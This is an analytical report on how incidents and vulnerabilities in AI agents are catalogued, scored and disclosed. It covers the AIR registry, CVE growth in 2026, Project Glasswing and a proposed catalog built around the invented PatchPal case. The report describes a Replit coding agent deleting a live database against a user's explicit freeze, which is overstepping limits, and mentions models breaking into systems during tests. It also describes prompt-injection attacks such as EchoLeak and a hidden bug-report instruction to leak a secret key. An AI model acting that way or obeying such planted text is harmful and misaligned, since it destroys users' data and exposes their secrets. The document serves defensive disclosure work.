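The field for actual harm matters because people use "incident" loosely. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on the message. The title of a 2026 paper by Reddy and Gujral calls this attack, EchoLeak, a "real-world" exploit, and OWASP's announcement mentions it among cases in which hidden prompts turned assistants into "silent exfiltration engines." But Kumar and colleagues found no record of a customer losing data, so AIR counts EchoLeak as a demonstration.

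Their main result is that harm depends mostly on how an event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a flaw, usually to its supplier first | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involved real harm. This percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it would have fallen if researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, even with the same number of harmful incidents.

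The choice of sources has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues based their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of these (24 percent) involved real harm. One independent researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Without those 75 records, the share involving real harm rises to 31 percent.

Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the same 336 records can't show it, because nobody knows how many agents of each kind were running without trouble. Fully autonomous systems did real harm in 54 percent of their records and assistants in only 8 percent, but 76 of the 83 records about assistants were disclosures or demonstrations, which hardly ever harm anyone. Among failures without an attacker, fully autonomous systems did harm in 13 of 16 records and semi-autonomous ones in 16 of 17.

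The registry's best use may be to find gaps in tests. InjecAgent tests agents on 1,054 cases that combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every case is an indirect prompt injection hidden in what a tool returns, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong files on its own initiative. AIR lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused someone real harm. Even without failure rates, test designers can see from these that they should cover such failures too.

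We don't know how consistently other people would apply AIR's labels. One curator assigned or settled all the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records while looking at the curator's answers. People tend to accept an answer they can already see, so Kumar and colleagues were right not to calculate an agreement rate from this check. They marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself had acted. Depending on how those are resolved, the share of records with real harm, among those where an agent acted, could be from 27 to 42 percent. The inspector general's test of CVSS, in which two people scored the same flaw separately, would be a good model for a proper check.

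The team also discloses a conflict of interest, since its employer sells security products for agents. A correction process independent of the employer wasn't yet running in September. The team reviews the live registry weekly, which makes AIR much more active than AVID was in 2026. But the employer could lose interest in AIR, as the owner of the Open Source Vulnerability Database's paid successor did with the free site.

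### A numbering authority, an exchange and the companies' own lists

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, announced that the CVE Program had made it a CNA. Its initial scope covers only flaws in its own software tools, according to its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* also described the scope as narrow. Because the announcement was part of the alliance's AI security foundation's plans for securing agents, readers could easily have mistaken the alliance for a CNA for agentic AI.

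The foundation says it is working with existing CNAs toward coordinating the disclosure of agent flaws. It could be useful as a neutral organization that assigns IDs when an agent combines products from several suppliers and none of them accepts responsibility. It can't do that now, and even with a wider scope it would have to follow CVE's rules, which exclude most misbehavior that doesn't affect security.

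On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations associated with the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed sharing incidents outside CVE through a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster (2026) lists its draft principles in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and affected organizations would hear about them promptly. Reviewers would examine everything that contributed, including the model, its tools, its safeguards and the people in charge. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings based on their findings.

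Near misses are the best argument for confidentiality. If an agent tries to open a restricted file and fails, nobody outside the company will hear about it unless the company reports it, and the company has little reason to report something embarrassing. But other companies running the same agent with looser permissions would want to know. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety also collects near misses, though NASA warns that its reports can't show how often something happens. SAFE's reports would have the same limitation.

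Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that existing disclosure methods don't fit agents. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, Krell said, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." That is true of some cases, but the overly permissive default in Claude Code got both a CVE ID and a patch. SAFE would be most useful when nothing in a product is clearly broken.

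SAFE was still a proposal in August, and its backers had asked for public input on how it should work. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single supplier can control the findings, but the principles Muncaster lists don't include a source of funding. Outside researchers can check a CVE or AIR record against its references, but SAFE's confidentiality means they would have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

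AI companies also publish incidents involving their own agents. Anthropic has described break-ins by its models during tests, and OpenAI publishes cases of its agents misbehaving. These records can be the most informative because the company has the logs. An outsider who discovered one of the break-ins Anthropic described would have seen an intruder but couldn't have known that the model's instructions described the target as simulated.

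But unless a law requires a report, the company decides what counts as an incident and when to announce it. A supplier that writes its own CVE records has the same conflict of interest, but an outsider can take a public flaw to the supplier's Root. Nobody supervises a company's own incident list this way. Outside testers can find some of the incidents missing from these lists. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organizations. The company lists also don't share a format or a set of IDs, so someone has to read them all and copy the cases into a registry such as AIR.

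### One deleted database, three classifications

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, reportedly deleted a company's live database. The user had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. No attacker was involved. The event is AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry and one of the examples in OWASP's announcement of its list for agents.

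| Scheme | Where the event belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | Rogue agents (ASI10) | The agent acted on its own against its instructions |
| The risk list in AIVSS | Tool misuse | The agent turned legitimate permissions to a destructive use |
| Agent Incident Registry | Failure without an attacker, real harm, semi-autonomous | Data was lost, and the agent ran several commands without approval for each |

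The first row is OWASP's own choice. OWASP's AIVSS has a separate list of ten risks for agents, with no category for rogue agents. The closest match is a scenario under tool misuse in which an agent with broad permissions misunderstands an instruction and runs a valid command with catastrophic results. The registry's labels follow from its rules. AVID's older taxonomy has no category for what an agent does with its tools, so its editors would probably have had to file the event under something like model stability.

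The two OWASP lists classify the Replit case differently because "authorized" can mean two things. The agent's account must have had permission to delete the database, because the command worked. In that sense the agent stayed within its authority and used a tool badly. But the user had told it to change nothing, so in another sense it went far beyond its authority. The Top 10 also has a category for tool misuse (ASI02), which Kumar and colleagues apply when an agent uses a tool unsafely within its permissions. That describes the Replit case too, so even the Top 10 alone doesn't settle how to classify it.

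The choice of label affects how people respond. Someone who reads "rogue agent" will suspect the model and may want to retrain it or watch it for deception, while someone who reads "tool misuse" will probably remove the agent's ability to delete live databases. Removing that ability is quicker and works regardless of why the model acted as it did. The label could also change public statistics. A government that counted rogue agents would include this event under one OWASP list but have no category for it under the other.

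AIR avoids part of the problem by recording separately who acted, whether anyone attacked and whether harm resulted. Two people who disagree about the word "rogue" could still agree on all three. To resolve the rest of their disagreement, they would need to know exactly what the agent had permission to do. AIR has a field for the agent's access to tools, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records in the September 2026 version.

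## 2026: AI-discovered vulnerabilities and the strain on CVE

The catalogs of AI flaws were still small in 2026, but the CVE list was growing faster than ever, partly because AI models had become good at finding flaws in ordinary software. In April, Jerry Gamblin, a researcher who tracks CVE's growth, forecast about 70,000 new records for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). FIRST's midyear forecast was about 66,000, but both forecasts were out of date by fall.

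| Period | New CVE records | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,171 | 132 |
| January to mid-April 2026 | 18,247 | 174 |
| Mid-April to mid-September | about 49,000 | about 310 |
| Mid-September to November 9 | about 26,000 | about 500 |

The last two rows are approximate because they rely on totals from two different counts. Starks gives a total of more than 67,000 by mid-September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 93,450 by November 9. Based on these totals, CVE appears to have been adding records almost four times as fast in October as in 2025.

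A longer list could contain more trivial flaws, so the research group Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The count for June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, and that more people looking for bugs may also have contributed.

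AI wasn't the only cause of the growth. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reported that the number of records through April was 46 percent above FIRST's February forecast, and that two organizations accounted for almost all of the excess. They were probably GitHub and VulnCheck. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, FIRST's midyear update reported that GitHub's advisories had risen 449 percent in a year. VulnCheck's assignments of CVE numbers had risen 3,119 percent as it worked through old flaws that had none. So some of the early growth came from clearing a backlog, as in 2017, though AI may also have contributed to GitHub's increase.

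### What became of Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving selected companies access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

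Outsiders can't count most of what the partners find, because companies may fix flaws in their own products without announcing them. But Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| What happened | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
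| Maintainers received it after review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received it without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic also counts 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories for these findings, and one finding can have both.

Most suspected flaws never reach the software's maintainers. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw they review, judge its severity and write the report. Anthropic calls this work the "rate limiting step." Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws reached maintainers. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many real ones.

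Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws they received. In May, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Most maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

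By November, the 90 days had run out for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed fewer than half of them. Some of the reports may not have needed a fix, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without review at the maintainers' request. Still, the shortage of maintainers' time seems the most lasting of the three reasons.

In May, 88 of the 97 fixed flaws had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory, so getting a public identifier was not the main obstacle. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, so a flaw that nobody has had time to fix may also have no public identifier.

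### Disagreement over the figures

VulnCheck calls the results underwhelming. By its count, 442 CVE records credited Anthropic with the discovery, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of those flaws. The small share is good evidence that Anthropic's own reports didn't cause most of CVE's growth. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview's effect, because partners that use the model on their own products don't have to credit Anthropic.

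Some of VulnCheck's other comparisons are unfair. It compares 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 findings, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines those findings as every crash or suspicion the model produced, before anyone checked it. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 fixes are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard shows 629 fixes.

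The ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. More than a fifth of the entries, about 1,650 of 7,349, are marked as duplicates, which Anthropic defines as bugs that Claude itself had already reported under another entry. VulnCheck instead took the label to mean that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic withheld them.

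Anthropic's success rate also has limitations. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The rate also includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. According to VulnCheck, they had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Projects that sign up for the service can ask for unreviewed reports, and according to Cornelißen, the service had sent out nearly 5,000.

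Claude also tends to overrate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. When about nine in ten reports are labeled high or critical, the label does little to help maintainers find the worst flaws first.

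In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The ledger partly addresses this objection, but it omits the name of each affected project until the disclosure period ends, so outsiders must wait months to check a finding.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

Unlike Glasswing's reports, which concern real code, some vulnerability reports are fabricated. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a free database engine built into phones, web browsers and many other products. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reported that 54 were fabricated, probably by a language model. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

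Berger, who works for the security company JFrog, downloaded the SQLite versions that the advisories named, compared the claims with the code and ran the supposed attacks. For example, CVE-2026-51302, which had a severity score of 9.8, attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added only in 2025, long after the version in the advisory. Another advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third listed a new release as the fix, but the file in question hadn't changed.

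The inventions reached the NVD in a few steps:

1. Someone requested CVE IDs from MITRE, whose public form doesn't verify who is asking.
2. MITRE published records that linked to the GitHub advisories.
3. The NVD copied the records and showed several as critical, and CISA's analysts agreed.
4. Other organizations picked them up. Red Hat at first gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6.

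Nobody who handled the reports had to reproduce the attack. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that organizations assigning CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code mostly rely on an "honor system," because they often lack the money or software to reproduce a report. Berger thinks the NVD was a safety net until its analysts fell behind in 2024. That is doubtful, since reproducing flaws isn't one of the four tasks the inspector general lists for the analysts. A well-staffed NVD might have noticed the missing functions, but it might also have added standardized product names to the fake reports.

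Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE made no attempt to contact the project, though CVE's rules normally require it. A phone call or an email might have been enough to expose the fakes. Hipp publicly warned about them on July 29, and MITRE rejected them two days later, after several organizations had complained.

SQLite could assign CVE numbers to its own flaws if it became a CNA. When someone sent Hipp the instructions, he replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." A small project therefore has to either take on the paperwork or let outsiders describe its flaws.

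The records were public for only a few days, but companies often open repair tickets automatically for critical flaws. Berger also warns that an AI agent assigned to fix one of these flaws might change working code while looking for a function that isn't there.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE program. The program's July pilot would let leading ones number flaws their models find in other people's software, a broader role than numbering flaws in their own products. The CVE Program sets out how a participant should handle a finding:

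1. **Reproduce it.** The company needs evidence that others can reproduce, and a person has to validate the finding. The record must identify the weakness, the affected versions and a place to download the product.
2. **Check who should number it.** If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company may not assign an ID. If the project's security policy names another CNA, the company has to try to work with that one first. It also has to check for duplicates and take unclear cases to a Root.
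3. **Tell the supplier.** A supplier that isn't a CNA can choose any CNA to assign the ID. If nobody has done so after 72 hours, the AI company can assign one and publish the record.
4. **Help with the repair.** The company should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said that they don't want one.

The company should also refuse to assign an ID if attackers could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic setup. This would keep out many technically correct findings that waste administrators' time, although people can easily disagree about what is realistic.

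The 72-hour rule is the riskiest part for small projects. Ordinary CNAs face the same limit when a flaw is already public, but in the pilot the 72 hours seem to start when the company contacts the supplier. By itself, the rule would let a company publish a flaw after three days, when a volunteer may not have seen the message. The pilot also requires coordinated disclosure and asks companies to minimize avoidable exposure before a fix, so a responsible participant would wait longer. A safer rule would let the company reserve an ID after 72 hours but not publish the record until the disclosure period ends.

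The pilot requires human validation, which preserves the bottleneck that Anthropic describes. That is probably right for now, because a company that published records as fast as its models found suspected vulnerabilities would shift the checking to maintainers and scanner companies, which have fewer people to do it. But the pilot applies only to its participants, so it wouldn't have stopped the SQLite fakes.

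After six months, the program will review the results, the risks, the extra work and the value to people who use the records. It may then continue, change, expand or end the pilot. The review will fall in early 2027, too late to help with the surge of 2026.

### Whether more names mean more risk

On July 30, the day Berger published the SQLite findings, the CVE program held an online forum on AI discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled," Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws, which are just as dangerous before they have a number, and that the list is growing partly because more organizations are documenting them. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), only a small fraction of CVE records need urgent action, and talk of an apocalypse can push managers into bad decisions.

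Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) supports part of this, reporting that the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total rose. But if the total doubled, the number of critical flaws stayed about the same.

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities measure the danger better than counts of CVE records. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace the year would end with about 210, an increase of two-thirds, while the number of new CVE records was roughly doubling. So the forum's speakers were right that the number of records exaggerates the danger, but the danger had grown too. The researchers also think attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly attack machines whose owners haven't installed them. If so, administrators have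 less time than they used to for installing a patch after a flaw is announced.

The forum's survey was less reassuring than Gamblin's talk. Participants described backlogs, burnout, wrong reports that now look professional, and report volumes that had grown tenfold or more. Many also said AI helped them draft records and reproduce flaws. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than the maintainers who receive their reports. The survey can't show how common these problems are, because people who were struggling may have been more likely to attend and the organizers treated it as a trial run.

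Some speakers suggested remedies. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, is developing MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a maintainer sees it. That check would have caught several of the fake SQLite reports. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA suggested that models rate severity better when they answer each CVSS question separately than when they choose a score directly. Chris Nims of Capital One said its engineers could spend longer debating whether a flaw was exploitable than fixing it. About 80 percent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. A bank with its own engineers can work this way more easily than curl can.

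### Gold Eagle

The White House had announced its own response, Gold Eagle, two weeks earlier. The clearinghouse will use AI to combine vulnerability findings from government and industry, identify the critical ones and coordinate repairs. The White House, CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments are taking part, along with open-source groups and infrastructure companies that the administration didn't name, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Observers expected Anthropic to join.

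CVE was never meant to determine which maintainers need help first when thousands of flaws are waiting for a fix. Gold Eagle could help with that, but it can't order a company to fix anything, and bringing the findings together won't by itself give volunteer maintainers more time.

At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle, how it would protect the data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. The omission about data protection is the most worrying, because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, lost control of its EternalBlue exploit before owners had patched their machines. Companies will also want to know whether the government may use what they report for its own hacking.

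Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That seems reasonable if someone is clearly in charge of it. Two federal programs, at CISA and NIST, have already spent months analyzing the same flaws separately.

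### The same pressures on a catalog of agent flaws

A catalog of AI agent flaws would probably receive a similar flood of reports if it accepted them from anyone, because a model that can search software for mistakes can also write thousands of prompts and try them on other agents.

Duplicates would be harder to spot in a catalog for AI agents. Two reports of a flaw in code can point to the same location, and Anthropic still recorded about 1,650 repeats of its own findings. A hidden instruction that fools the email agent might work in many different wordings, with no line number to show that they exploit the same flaw.

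Fake reports about AI agents would also be harder to disprove. To check a report about SQLite, Berger could download the right version and count the lines. If a reported prompt doesn't work on a hosted agent, the reporter may have invented it, the supplier may have changed the model, or the checker may have been unlucky. If an attack works one time in five, ten separate tries will all fail about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and it takes 14 tries to bring that below 5 percent. Each try costs money, and an agent with real tools needs a safe place to run.

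Inflated severity would probably be worse as well, at least with a system like AIVSS, which calls for more judgment than CVSS.

The burden on suppliers would be uneven. OpenAI or Anthropic can pay people to read reports, but a volunteer who maintains a plugin for one of their agents would be in much the same position as the maintainers of curl.

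## What a durable catalog of AI agent flaws must record and do

A catalog of AI agent flaws would have to handle duplicates, fakes and inflated ratings like those that reached CVE in 2026, and describe flaws that don't fit in a CVE record. An invented case shows most of these difficulties.

PatchPal is a coding agent that helps maintain open-source software. A stranger files a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to post the project's secret key in a comment. The key gives access to the project's private files. A developer asks PatchPal to look into the bug. The agent reads the report, finds the key among the settings on the developer's computer and posts it in a public comment. A researcher reproduces the leak in a test project with a fake key and wants to report it.

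### One flaw or several

If the same trick works on coding agents from four suppliers, it would count as four separate flaws under CVE's rules. Customers need them separated because one supplier's fix doesn't protect the other three suppliers' customers. But someone who runs a fifth agent would want to look up the trick itself, which CVE doesn't list.

The catalog therefore needs a flaw entry for each affected product and a pattern entry for what the flaws have in common. This case would produce four flaws and one pattern, and any public total should list both counts separately. If 300 products run on one model, the model should get a flaw entry, and each product should get its own entry only if someone has shown a harmful result in it. Otherwise a single prompt could add 300 entries, most of them guesses.

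Editors would then have to decide which flaws share a pattern, even though two prompts can exploit the same weakness without sharing a word. To find duplicates for the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues compared identifiers, quotations, suppliers, dates and titles, and a person reviewed every proposed match. That works for news of an event but less well for prompts. A better rule would be that two flaws share a pattern if the same restriction would stop both. This follows from the advice of Salomon and colleagues to repair an agent's setup instead of blocking one action.

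Editors will sometimes merge entries by mistake. They should keep a public record of each merge, as Kumar and colleagues do, so that someone can undo it. They should also never reuse an ID.

### Versions that change without notice

A CVE record can list versions 3.0 to 3.2 of a conventional program as affected, and that stays true. But PatchPal 3.2 sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, and that company can change the model at any time. The flaw might then disappear or get worse while the version number stays at 3.2.

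The record needs the agent's version, the date of each test, the model's exact version if the supplier discloses it, and how the tester accessed the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the tester's location, because local laws can matter.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, could supply some of the missing version history. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report, including a release date, whenever they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A catalog could link its test dates to these reports. Developers can still make smaller changes without announcing them, and a small change may make a prompt work or fail.

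Test results also go out of date, and repeating the tests costs money. If a catalog had 2,000 entries and each retest cost $50, testing everything four times a year would cost $400,000. A catalog could more realistically retest only the most serious flaws on a schedule and show the date of the last successful attack at the top of every record. A reader who sees that nobody has reproduced a flaw for 14 months can then decide how much to trust the record.

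### Proof for a flaw that appears only sometimes

The researcher tries the PatchPal attack 100 times and it succeeds 12 times. The obvious summary is that it works 12 percent of the time, but another 100 trials might easily produce 8 successes or 17. The record should therefore give a range of plausible rates. Kumar and colleagues use a standard method, the 95 percent Wilson interval, for the proportions in their registry, and it works for success rates too. For a success rate *p* in *n* trials, the limits are:

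[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96, the value for 95 percent. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100:

(0.12 + 0.0192 ± 0.0665) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.070 and 0.198

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 20 percent. If many researchers ran such tests and calculated their intervals this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. More trials give a narrower interval:

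| Successes | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 12 in 100 | 12% | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| 120 in 1,000 | 12% | 10.1% to 14.2% |
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Without the interval, people would read too much into small differences. If the supplier changed the model and the attack then worked 5 times in 100, the new interval would be about 2 to 11 percent. That overlaps with the old one, so the apparent improvement could well be luck.

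Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. At 12 percent, an attacker who files ten such bug reports has about a 72 percent chance of getting the key at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. The low and high ends of the interval give chances of about 52 and 89 percent.

The interval only accounts for chance, though, and a researcher can get an inflated rate without cheating. Suppose someone tries 50 wordings that each work 5 percent of the time, and tests each one 100 times. There is about a 76 percent chance that the best one succeeds at least 10 times. If it does, and the researcher reports only that wording, the attack will look at least twice as reliable as it is. The record should state how many wordings the researcher tried, and the reported rate should come from new trials of the chosen wording.

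A volunteer may not be able to run a hundred trials. The catalog could accept a report with fewer, mark it as provisional and show the wide interval so that readers know the estimate is uncertain. It shouldn't reject a report just because the attack usually fails.

### Severity that depends on permissions

PatchPal can leak a key only if it has access to it. The same hidden instruction might do nothing in one company's setup and let a stranger rewrite the company's software in another, so a single severity score would be wrong for at least one of the companies.

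The agent's effective authority is what matters. Salomon and colleagues use this term for what an agent can do given its combined tools, credentials, network access and safeguards. It can be much less than what the tools' manuals describe, because safeguards may reliably block some actions. It can also be more than what any single permission allows. For example, permission to read settings and permission to post comments are both ordinary, but together they can let the agent leak a key.

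The CVSS formula can show the difference. The attacker can be anywhere on the network (0.85) and needs no account (0.85), but the attack usually fails (0.44 for high complexity) and a developer has to ask the agent to read the report (0.62). The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62 in every setup, and only the impact changes:

| What PatchPal can do | Impact | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
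| Read bug reports, with no secrets in reach | 0 | 0 |
| Read the key and post comments | 3.60 | 5.3 |
| Also change the project's code without approval | 5.18 | 6.8 |

An analyst who called the attack easy, because the attacker can keep trying, would get 6.5 and 8.1 for the last two rows.

Companies with thousands of flaws to sort through want one number for each, so they have reason to object to a table of scores. Their scanners also usually can't detect what an agent has permission to do. The catalog should therefore mark the row that matches the supplier's default settings, so that software can use its score when an agent's actual permissions are unknown. Suppliers would have to provide those settings, because outsiders seldom can. Kumar and colleagues, for example, had too little information on agents' access to tools to use it in their analysis.

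### What counts as fixed

Some agent flaws can be fixed in the same way as conventional software flaws. Salomon and colleagues point out that the 2025 defects in Claude Code and the Zed Agent Panel, another coding tool, both had affected versions and a patch. An administrator could therefore install the patch and close the ticket.

PatchPal's supplier might instead train the model to ignore hidden instructions. If the attack then fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 380 failures in a row. Even then, the trials would cover only the wordings tested, and the supplier might have blocked only the reported sentence.

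Taking the key out of the agent's reach is a better fix and easier to check. The model may still obey the stranger, but it has no key to send. Salomon and colleagues accept four kinds of evidence for closing a record: the harmful effect is out of reach, it is smaller, something reliably blocks it, or a named person has accepted the risk. The catalog could use these as statuses instead of just "fixed," although the last one belongs in a company's own records, since one customer's tolerance for risk is of little use to others.

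Better logs help people investigate a leak but don't prevent one, so they shouldn't change a flaw's status. Approval requests are harder to judge. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed requests become "click-through theater" because people get tired and approve everything. A supplier that relies on approvals should have to show that users stop the attack.

Separate entries for flaws and patterns mostly address an objection suppliers may raise, that their records will stay open for years if the model never becomes fully resistant. The PatchPal entry can be closed once the agent can no longer access the key, even though the pattern entry stays open as long as models follow instructions in hidden text.

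### What to withhold

A catalog containing the working text of every unfixed attack would help attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no copies by default, but a catalog has to keep something to be useful. It can publish the affected product, the conditions and a workaround first, and the exact wording of the attack later.

If the catalog withholds an attack's wording, defenders can't test their own agents with it, and fake reports are harder to expose. The catalog can partly address this by publishing a fingerprint of the text, as Anthropic does for the flaws in its ledger, and by having a second tester reproduce the attack before publication. After a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, the catalog should publish the text unless its editors explain publicly why they need to withhold it longer. They might do so for a jailbreak that still works on three companies' models.

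The catalog should never publish certain material, including working passwords, customers' data, details of one company's setup, content that is illegal to possess, and dangerous answers such as a poison recipe.

### A complete record

With these requirements, the record of the PatchPal flaw might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Flaw | AGF-2026-0412: PatchPal reveals secret keys when a bug report tells it to |
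| Pattern | AGP-0031: instructions hidden in material that an agent fetches |
| Cause | CWE-349, accepting untrusted data along with trusted data |
| Product | PatchPal 3.0 to 3.2, default settings |
| Model | Model M, version of September 28, 2026, reached through PatchPal from Germany |
| Test dates | October 5 and 6, 2026; last successful attack October 19 |
| Conditions | The agent reads public bug reports, can reach a key and posts comments without approval |
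| What the task allowed | Diagnosing the bug; neither the request nor the project's rules allowed publishing a key |
| Proof | 12 successes in 100 new trials (7% to 20%), after trying 6 wordings; a second tester got 9 in 100 (5% to 16%) |
| Known harm | None; both testers used a fake key |
| Severity | 5.3 by default; 6.8 if the agent can also change code without approval; 0 if no secrets are in reach |
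| Status | Open in 3.0 to 3.2; closed in 3.3, which keeps keys out of the agent's reach |
| Workaround | Remove keys from the agent's settings, or require approval for comments |
| Withheld | Exact wording, until January 5, 2027; fingerprint published |
| Reporter | Anonymous; declares no financial interest |
| Next test | When Model M changes, or by April 2027 |

The field for what the task allowed comes from Salomon and colleagues' proposed record for permission gaps. Evidence may support or contradict the claim that the task allowed an action, or leave the question open, and they don't count an open question as a violation. Publishing the key is easy to classify, but the case would be harder if the developer had asked PatchPal to share its settings with the person who reported the bug.

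Sixteen fields are a lot to ask of a volunteer. The reporter could supply the product, the conditions, the test results and the wording, and the supplier or an analyst could add the rest. An empty field should read "unknown," so that nobody takes a missing report of harm to mean no harm occurred. Software should also be able to read the record. But Longpre and colleagues worry that machine-readable formats favor large organizations that can afford to connect their systems, so the catalog would also need an ordinary web form.

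### A queue that doesn't grow forever

Someone has to check these records, and a catalog that promises to analyze every report can fail through arithmetic alone. The backlog at the end of each month is:

New backlog = old backlog + arrivals − capacity

If a catalog receives more reports each month than its staff can process, its backlog grows by the difference. If the staff can process more than arrive, the number of months needed to clear the backlog is its size divided by the monthly difference. NIST could have used this calculation to see that its 2024 target for clearing the NVD backlog was out of reach.

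If a catalog received 900 reports a month and a full analysis took two hours, analysts with a total of 1,200 hours a month could finish only 600. Without a triage rule, the backlog would grow by 300 a month and reach 3,600 after a year. If the analysts worked in order of arrival, a new report would then wait six months, even if attackers were already using the flaw.

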